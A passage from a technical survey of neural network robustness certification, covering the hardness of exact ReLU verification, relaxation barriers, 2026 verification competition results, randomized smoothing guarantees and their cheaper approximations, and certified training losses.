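Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a network can encode any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A clause might be "a or b or not c". With true written as 1 and false as 0, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the sum of such units over all clauses is zero only if every clause holds. A few more units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that can always determine whether the sum reaches zero can therefore solve every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that quickly in every case.

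Each additional unstable unit can double the number of cases a verifier has to check. Fifty unstable units allow about $10^{15}$ cases, and in the worst case branch and bound has to check them all, which would take some 36 years at a million cases per second. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, could take several hours to find the minimal perturbation for one input point of a network with five input variables and 300 units.

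The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that a given problem is hard. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all 100. A bound can close a branch long before every unit in it is fixed, which removes all the cases below that branch.

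The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network expresses it. Another set in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable units. For instance, a unit that is always on passes on its input $v$, which equals $c + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c-v)$ for any constant $c$. Choosing $c$ within the range of $v$ replaces the stable unit with two unstable ones. The minimal perturbation stays the same, but the verifier has more cases to check.

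### The barrier for one unit at a time

Before branching, the quality of a proof depends on the relaxation, and researchers spent several years trying to improve it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that CROWN, Fast-Lin, interval bounds, zonotope methods (which use parallel upper and lower lines) and Wong and Kolter's method all belong to one family. These methods all replace each nonlinearity separately with a convex set. For ReLU the tightest such set is the triangle, so no method in the family can give a tighter bound than the linear program built from triangles.

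Some of these methods work on the dual problem, where any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and search for the multipliers that give the best one. Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU and most common activations, the best dual bound equals the best bound from the original relaxation. Working on the dual can save computation, but it cannot improve on that bound.

They then computed the limit itself, which took more than 22 years of processor time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with ordinary and with robust training, the best possible bound on the minimal ℓ∞ perturbation was only slightly larger than Wong and Kolter's. An attack found perturbations 1.5 to 5 times larger than the bound. A weak attack could explain part of that gap. But a gap also remained when they measured error under attack, and for some networks they had exact values from a mixed-integer solver, which showed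 that the relaxation caused the gap there.

Relaxing each ReLU separately can give a loose bound, even with only two units. Let $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with both features between −1 and 1. The true maximum of $y_1+y_2$ is 2. The triangle relaxation allows $y_1 \le (x_1+x_2+2)/2$ and $y_2 \le (x_1-x_2+2)/2$. These bounds add up to $x_1+2$, which reaches 3 by combining two outputs that no real input produces together.

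### Ways past the barrier

A constraint on both units together removes the error. The inequality $y_1+y_2 \le x_1+1$ holds at all four corners of the square, and because the left side is convex, it also holds everywhere inside. Adding it to the linear program lowers the maximum from 3 to 2. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane because it excludes some of the relaxation's impossible solutions while allowing every real behaviour of the network.

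Branch and bound can produce cutting planes as a by-product. If the verifier has proved that no adversarial example exists with units 3 and 7 both on, the inequality $a_3 + a_7 \le 1$ excludes that combination in every other branch, where $a_3$ and $a_7$ are the units' on/off variables. α,β-CROWN uses such cuts, along with more general ones, to tighten its backward bounds.

The barrier applies to relaxations that use only the single number entering a unit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one unit at a time but considers all the inputs that feed it, which is enough to overcome the barrier. In the margin example, checking the four corners of the ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0.5) confirms that the second unit's output $y$ never exceeds $z_1 - z_2/2$ in the ball. The margin is therefore at least $z_1+z_2-(z_1-z_2/2) = 1.5\,z_2$, which is positive everywhere inside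 the ball. This one linear inequality gives the exact radius of 0.5 without a split, whereas the triangle relaxation reached only 0.417. In experiments on standard verification networks, a fast algorithm with such inequalities outperformed the strongest algorithm that the barrier permits.

A ReLU unit satisfies $y \ge 0$, $y \ge v$ and $y(y-v) = 0$, and a semidefinite program relaxes these quadratic conditions for many units jointly. The bounds are usually tighter than those from linear relaxations but take much more computation. *Cascading Robustness Verification* compares the two approaches on an MNIST network. A linear relaxation certified 14 per cent of the inputs and a semidefinite one 22 per cent, while an attack showed that at most 48 per cent could be robust. Running the linear method first, and the semidefinite method only on the remaining inputs, certified 36 per cent and cut the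 time from 156 to 72 minutes. The combination certified more inputs partly because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge within its budget, so the linear method certified some inputs that the semidefinite one had missed.

Cuts, richer constraints and semidefinite programs make each bound tighter but take more computation, while branching improves accuracy by computing many quick bounds. The strongest current tools combine fast backward bounds with branching on graphics processors, and add cuts where the tighter bounds justify the extra computation.

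### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. For the 2026 edition, the organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In most of the image problems, the verifier must determine whether a classifier's decision can change within a ball. Other problems concern controllers, power grids or database software, where the property is a permitted range for the output.

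A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. The organisers then scale the results so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100, which gives a set of 12 problems the same weight as a set of 1,080. Tools get no extra points for running faster.

The penalty for an incorrect answer can outweigh many correct ones. On one set of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 that counted as incorrect, and scored zero. On a set of problems designed to expose faulty verifiers, α,β-CROWN settled 59 of 60 correctly but lost first place to Vibecheck, which settled 53, because of a single penalty.

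The main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools:

| Place | Tool | Score | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

The highest possible score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when the results table in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed only seven tools. Vibecheck was a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University produced in about two months with an AI coding assistant. It combines most of the techniques described above, including branch and bound on a graphics processor.

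Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough measure of what branching adds. SuperSimple is a baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them succeeds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so branching was almost unnecessary there. On CIFAR-100 image classifiers, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of branching, because the CIFAR-100 set excluded every image that plain CROWN could certify, and because SuperSimple produced results on fewer sets.

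### Which networks are within reach

The table lists what α,β-CROWN settled, by proof or counterexample, on some of the sets.

| Network | Parameters | Input features | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice, 300 units | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers, 128 units | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Fully connected image classifiers, 7 layers of 250 units | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
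| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table, VGGNet-16, was easy to verify, while one of the smallest, a vision transformer, had the most unsolved problems. The VGGNet-16 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and a small enough ball leaves most units stable in a network of any size. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, but they multiply activations with each other, and linear bounds are looser for a product than for a ReLU. They were tested at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, one step of brightness per pixel, with a limit of 100 seconds per image.

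The tool Act claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. The proposers had already removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof in this set would probably not be penalized. They also warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. Act's result needs independent confirmation before it counts as progress on transformers.

The radii in the image sets are small. The traffic sign problems go up to 15 brightness steps, but no tool proved any property of those networks, whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems and left the other nine unresolved. A new set uses classifiers from certified training, at radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. It includes problems chosen because α,β-CROWN had timed out on them, and the tool settled 38 of 60.

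Verifiers can handle large networks that have few inputs. The problems included image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting units. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving each pixel's range once would already create more boxes than any computer could check.

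The sets contain no large language model. The sentence classifiers come closest, but the proofs cover only a network with one hidden layer that takes 30 numbers as input. A separate language model, which the verifier does not analyse, turns each sentence into those numbers. The proposers rewrote sentences, ran the rewrites through the language model and drew a box around the results. A proof covers every point in the box, but not a new rewrite whose numbers fall outside it.

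## Guarantees estimated by random sampling

The verifiers in the competition need a network's weights, and they slow down as more units become unstable within the ball. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and certifies the majority vote among them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses. Two earlier proofs, one based on differential privacy and one on information theory, gave valid but smaller radii for the same vote.

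### The vote and the base classifier

Let $f$ be the base classifier, which can be any function that assigns a class to an input. The noise $\varepsilon$ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, one per feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability of class $c$ at $x$, and the smoothed classifier $g$, are

$$p_c(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad g(x) = \arg\max_c\, p_c(x).$$

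The certificate applies only to $g$, so deploying $f$ alone carries no guarantee. Suppose $f$ is wrong on a tiny patch of inputs next to $x$. An attacker can fool $f$ by moving the input into that patch. But few noisy copies land there, so the probabilities hardly change and $g$ keeps its answer.

### Deriving the radius

Suppose class A has probability $p > 1/2$ at $x$. If an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the noisy copies come from a Gaussian centred at $x+\delta$. How much class A's probability falls depends on the region where $f$ answers A, but the method uses only that region's probability under the original Gaussian, $p$. The proof therefore uses the worst case, which is the region with the lowest probability under the shifted Gaussian among all regions with probability $p$ under the original.

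Let $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ be the densities of the original and the shifted Gaussian. Their ratio at a point $z$ is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The region that loses the most collects the points with the smallest ratios. These form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$:

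$$H = \big\{ z : \delta\cdot(z-x) \le \sigma\|\delta\|_2\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \big\}.$$

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the threshold is chosen so that $H$ has probability exactly $p$ at $x$. Any other region with probability $p$ must leave out part of $H$ and include an equally probable set of points outside it. Every point outside $H$ has a higher ratio than every point inside, so this exchange can only raise the probability under the shifted Gaussian. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

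Moving the centre by $\delta$ brings it closer to the flat boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the probability of $H$ falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This stays above one half, and class A keeps the majority, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5, a class that wins 80 per cent of the vote has a certified radius of 0.42, and one that wins 99 per cent has a radius of 1.16.

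With more than two classes, an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of every rival class gives the radius $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. For $p = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.2$, the radius is 0.55σ. Researchers usually set $p_B = 1-p$, which gives the simpler formula again and reduces the radius in this example to 0.25σ.

The result is also a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues note that later proofs showed that $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base classifier. The difference between two such scores therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the difference by $2/\sigma$ gives the radius. This constant comes from the smoothing noise, whereas LipNeXt builds a small constant into its layers.

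### When the radius is exact

For a linear base classifier with two classes, the vote agrees with the classifier everywhere and the radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. In the linear example with weight difference (3, 4) and margin 2, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.4. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes the margin by a Gaussian with standard deviation 2.5, so the classifier still predicts the same class with probability $\Phi(2/2.5) = \Phi(0.8)$, or about 79 per cent. The formula gives a radius of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

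Cohen and colleagues prove that the class probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius. For every perturbation beyond the radius, some base classifier has the same probabilities at $x$ but a different winning class at the perturbed input. The vote of the actual base classifier may withstand much larger perturbations. Suppose the input has one feature, σ is 1, and $f$ answers B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A elsewhere. At 0, class A wins 54 per cent of the vote, which certifies a radius of 0.1. But B's share is highest at 0, so A wins the vote at every input and the true radius is infinite.

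### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses an estimate. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies, count how many agree with that class, and compute a lower confidence bound on $p$. The procedure is designed so that the bound exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001. If the bound is above one half, they insert it into the formula. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

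Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the probability of that vote is $p^n$, and the lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this equals α, namely $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.99993, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$ is about 3.8. With these settings, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if the base classifier gives the same answer for every possible input.

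| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on the probability | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 noisy copies, but their formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million. The number of copies limits the radius mainly when the vote is nearly unanimous. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the estimated radius is about 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if the true probability were exactly 0.99.

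The 99.9 per cent confidence level applies to the random noise sampled to certify one input. The certified radius is correct unless the confidence bound is wrong, in which case the radius may be too large. Across 10,000 images, the procedure could produce up to ten such errors on average.

Predictions in deployment are also estimates. Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. An attacker who moves the input almost to the edge of the certified ball can bring the vote close to a tie and force many abstentions without changing the winning class.

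### More noise, larger radius, lower accuracy

At a fixed $p$, the radius grows in proportion to σ. But noise also hides the image, and $p$ falls. If σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. Doubling σ would double the radius if $p$ stayed the same, but if $p$ dropped to 0.85 the radius would shrink to 0.52. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers at several noise levels and reported the best level for each ℓ2 radius, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

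| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

These results on 500 test images date from 2019, when no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that standard smoothing of a residual network with σ = 0.5 certified 56.1 per cent of ImageNet images correctly at radius 0.14, using only 2,000 copies per image and an error probability of 5 per cent. At almost the same radius, the deterministic LipNeXt certifies 41.2 per cent on ImageNet and 81.7 per cent on CIFAR-10.

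### What the method does without, and what it pays

The proof makes no assumption about the base classifier $f$, which can have any architecture and any number of linear regions. Certification requires only answers to queries, not access to the weights. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a copy an ℓ2 distance of about 194 from $x$, while the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is 1.9. The certificate therefore relies on answers at points about a hundred times farther from $x$ than the radius it certifies. The region theorem, by contrast, uses only the affine map at $x$, and its guarantee ends where the first unit switches.

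In exchange, the user accepts a small probability of error and a large amount of computation. On a single graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with a 50-layer one. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 processor-hours, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026). A tight bound usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 network evaluations per input, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026).

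The method can certify any classifier, but it gives useful radii only when the base classifier's predictions stay consistent under noise. An ordinary classifier was not trained on images this noisy, so its predictions on them fluctuate. Lin and colleagues found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet drops sharply without noise in training. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images.

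### Denoisers in front of the classifier

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids retraining the classifier. A separate model removes the noise from each copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Together they form a base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise step by step, as highly effective denoisers that achieved the best results then available using off-the-shelf parts.

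The denoiser makes mistakes, so the classifier receives images that differ from those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) proposes training the classifier on the denoiser's most harmful errors. On MNIST at radius 1.25, certified accuracy rose from 89.8 to 92.0 per cent. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports a gain over the standard diffusion method of two percentage points on unaltered ImageNet images, but the gain shrinks at larger radii. The test used 250 images, so two points amount to five images.

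Discarding unclear noisy copies before the vote changes the calculation of the certified radius, unlike denoising, which applies the same rule to every copy wherever the copies are centred. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) give an example in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* with one input feature and σ = 1. Their filter keeps only copies below −1, which get label 0, and copies above 1, which get label 1. At −0.1, label 0 has 57.6 per cent of the remaining votes, and the standard formula gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because the winning label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

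The theorem bounds the probability of a fixed set of points, but a label's share of the remaining votes also depends on how many copies the filter keeps, which changes as the input moves. If the discarded copies are counted in the total, the two labels have 18.4 and 13.6 per cent, and the two-class formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The distinction also matters in practice, since Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside the radii stated for a published confidence filter.

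### The dimension limit for ℓ∞ balls

The ℓ2 radius does not depend on the number of features $d$, but the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as $d$ grows. Changing every feature by $r$ produces a change of ℓ2 size $r\sqrt d$, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by $\sqrt d$, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image. Tolerating changes of 2/255 in every value of an ImageNet image requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04, and at radius 3 Cohen and colleagues certified only 12 per cent of images. Changes of 8/255 require a radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies would require σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white.

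Choosing a different noise distribution does not remove the divisor. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any symmetric noise that is independent and identically distributed across features, with variance σ². They construct a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all features. The noise in this sum has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt d$, while changing every feature by $r$ moves the sum by $rd$. A change $r$ of the order of $\sigma/\sqrt d$ is therefore enough to flip the vote. For two classes with top probability $p$, their theorem gives

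$$r_\infty \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\,d\,(1-p)}}.$$

At $p$ = 0.99 this upper limit is $7.1\sigma/\sqrt d$, while Gaussian noise certifies $2.3\sigma/\sqrt d$, so at this probability no other noise of this kind can improve on Gaussian noise by more than a factor of about three. Some kinds do much worse. For noise drawn uniformly from a cube, the largest ℓ∞ radius is less than $2\sqrt3\,\sigma/d$, so it shrinks at least as fast as $1/d$.

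*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to every noise distribution, including distributions that differ from input to input. Under its definition, a useful scheme meets two conditions. A class that wins clearly at $x$ must still win everywhere within radius ε, and for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some classifier must be able to distinguish their noisy copies. In the ℓ∞ norm, no scheme meets both conditions with ε larger than a constant divided by $\sqrt d$. Blum and colleagues independently reached a related result in the same year, which Yang and colleagues summarize as showing that noise for norms above ℓ2 must be large in its individual components. Yang and colleagues regard that result as indirect evidence, because it does not directly limit how well the smoothed classifier can perform.

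These theorems apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities. An algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues collects more information about the base classifier and can certify larger radii, but it is 100 times slower. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names double sampling, which adds votes under a second noise distribution, as another possible way around the limit. The theorems do not imply that a vote is fragile outside its certified ball, and they do not restrict verifiers that work from the weights.

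Yang and colleagues' second condition is also stricter in the ℓ∞ norm than it may seem. Two images that differ in only one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at distance 1, and the condition requires the noise to leave them distinguishable. Images of different classes normally differ in many pixels and may remain distinguishable under much stronger noise.

Cohen and colleagues point out that enlarging a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel 16 times lets a classifier average the noise within each block. The classifier can then tolerate four times the noise level σ, which gives four times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ radius stays the same because $\sqrt d$, the square root of the input dimension, is also four times larger. Real photographs may not contain enough redundancy for this, and the ImageNet results at radius 3 suggest that classifiers in 2019 made little use of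 what redundancy there was.

For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up all changes, cube-shaped noise works best. Yang and colleagues derive which noise shape suits each norm and find a cube for ℓ1 and a sphere for ℓ2. Their ℓ1 results, with additional training techniques, were the best at the time:

| Dataset | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60% | 55% | 48% | 39% |
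| CIFAR-10, with pre-training | 74% | 62% | 48% | 33% |

ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, yet the radii at which accuracy stays useful are similar for both datasets. This agrees with the theory, which also rules out ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii that grow with the dimension.

### Cheaper certificates and what they give up

Standard smoothing estimates $p$ from scratch for every input. Two methods from 2026 do most of the sampling in advance and use those samples to calibrate a substitute that needs much less computation. But the resulting probability refers to a different event.

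Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the clean image in a single pass. Its predictions can be too high, so they take a set of calibration images, estimate the vote on each by sampling, and record how far the surrogate's prediction exceeds the lower confidence bound. They choose a correction large enough to cover, for example, 95 per cent of these differences and subtract it from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.95, the correction is 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the radius is $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.90)$, or 0.64, compared with 0.82 without the correction.

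The RRISE method came within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy of sampling with a fixed number of copies. It replaces up to 10,000 evaluations per input with one, and after about 100,000 queries this saves more computation than the preparation used.

Standard smoothing bounds the error probability for each input separately, whereas RRISE bounds it on average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. A rare kind of image could therefore get a false radius every time while the average stays within the bound. The guarantee also does not cover a radius computed at an input that an attacker has already altered, because that input does not come from the calibration distribution. Finally, the certificate describes the smoothed vote around $x$, so it does not prove that the surrogate used in deployment gives the same answer at every neighbouring point.

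Zargarbashi and colleagues address altered inputs with ProxC, a method that approves an input by a simple rule, for instance when the classifier's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold on calibration data so that at most a share α of future inputs are approved even though an attack has changed their prediction. Only the original image has to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and the attacker may then move it anywhere within the ball.

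The method applies the smoothing bound to the error rate. With α = 5 per cent, radius 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the threshold must keep the error rate on noisy calibration images, adjusted slightly for the size of the calibration set, below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - 0.28)$, or 2.7 per cent. An attack within the radius can then raise the rate to at most 5 per cent.

The table gives their ImageNet results for these settings. The share of images approved includes images with a wrong but stable label.

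| Method | Images approved | Evaluations per image, including the label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| ProxC, with smoothing for the images it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The evaluations for ProxC alone include 50 for the vote that chooses the label and one for the certificate. The trade-off is that an approval is no longer a proof about the individual image. The 5 per cent is an average over images, noise and possible calibration sets, so the true rate for one calibration set can be higher. It is also a share of all inputs, so if the rule approves 56 per cent of them, false approvals could make up almost 9 per cent of the approvals, and they could all fall in one class. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold separately for any input, class or subgroup.

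*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) also gives a bound that averages over the data. It limits the expected error of a vote over noisy inputs and weights when every input may change within a certain radius, but it does not show which individual predictions are stable.

Lin and colleagues still certify each input separately but replace the noisy evaluations with an approximation. They treat the network's last hidden layer as a linear function of the noise, which yields an approximate distribution of the class scores. They fit a simpler distribution to it and compute the confidence bound from samples of that simpler distribution. This was up to 494 times faster than standard smoothing on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

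The confidence bound accounts for the randomness of these samples but not for the difference between the fitted distribution and the network's real votes. A linear approximation at $x$ is least reliable far from $x$, where the noisy copies lie. Lin and colleagues argue that their certificates are valid and report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, but their lower bound is an estimate of the same top-class probability. If their certificate is larger than the standard one for the same network and noise, either the method has avoided some sampling loss or the approximation has overstated the probability. Only a proven limit on the approximation error can rule out the second possibility.

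## Training experiments and the accuracy that can be certified

Cohen and colleagues had to train their classifiers on noisy images before the votes were steady enough to certify. Verifiers that work from the weights depend on training even more. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma adversarially trained CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of ℓ∞ size 2/255. The network classified 88.2 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly, and 73.3 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2 per cent of the first 500 images. A second CNN-7, trained for certification, classified 81.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 70.7 per cent under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4 per cent of the same 500.

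### Training on a bound

A classifier learns by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the margins over the wrong classes shrink. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins $m_j$ of the correct class $y$ over the others, and it falls whenever a margin rises. A lower bound $\underline m_j$ on each margin over the whole ball therefore gives an upper bound on the loss that any perturbation can cause:

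$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-m_j(x+\delta)}\Big)\ \le\ \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-\underline m_j}\Big).$$

Certified training lowers the right-hand side. When it is below log 2 (about 0.69), every term in the sum is below 1, so every margin bound is positive and the training image has a certificate.

Wong and Kolter trained networks in this way in 2018, using bounds from their relaxation. Gowal and colleagues switched to interval bounds, which need much less computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that interval training was unstable unless the radius grew slowly from zero, over hundreds of passes through the data. While the radius grew, Gowal and colleagues also gradually shifted the weight from the ordinary loss to the bound. Shi and colleagues later shortened the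 schedule with a special initialisation, a regulariser and batch normalisation.

Intervals work in training even though they can prove almost nothing about an ordinary network. The two-unit network from the earlier sections helps to explain why. Intervals certify only half its true radius at (1, 0.5). A network that computes the same margin near that input with one unit, as $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, has an interval bound of $1-2\varepsilon$, so intervals certify the true radius, 0.5. The interval loss is lower for the one-unit network, so training moves the weights towards networks of that kind. Fewer functions have such a form, and accuracy on unaltered images falls.

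### Mixing an attack with a bound

Adversarial training minimizes the loss at a perturbed input found by an attack, and this loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Interval training minimizes an upper bound that is often far above the worst-case loss. Most recent methods aim for a training loss between these two bounds.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues, runs an attack, places a small box around the result, inside the original ball, and computes interval bounds for that box only. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the two losses:

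$$\mathcal L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{interval}}.$$

CC-IBP, from the same researchers, instead averages the margins and then computes the loss. A fourth method, TAPS, trains the first part of the network with interval bounds and the rest with an adversarial attack.

The table shows these losses for the two-unit network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.4, where the attack finds the true worst case. The SABR box has a quarter of the full radius, and α is one half for the other two mixtures.

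| Loss computed from | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | 1 | 0.31 |
| Attack | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| CROWN bound | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| SABR | 0 | 0.69 |
| CC-IBP | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| MTL-IBP | (averages the losses) | 0.82 |
| Interval bound | −0.6 | 1.04 |

A low mixed loss does not certify robustness, because SABR leaves out most of the perturbation ball and MTL-IBP gives the bound only partial weight. Networks are certified after training, usually with branch and bound.

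The weight on the bound is often very small. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet for a loss of this type. Lowering the weight raised accuracy on unaltered images and under attack across this range. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

### Why a tighter bound can train a worse network

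Interval training usually gave higher certified accuracy than training with linear relaxations, although the relaxations are tighter on almost any given network. This is surprising because a tighter bound is closer to the worst-case loss and would be expected to train a better network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2021) attributes the result to two other properties of the bounds, discontinuity and sensitivity to the weights.

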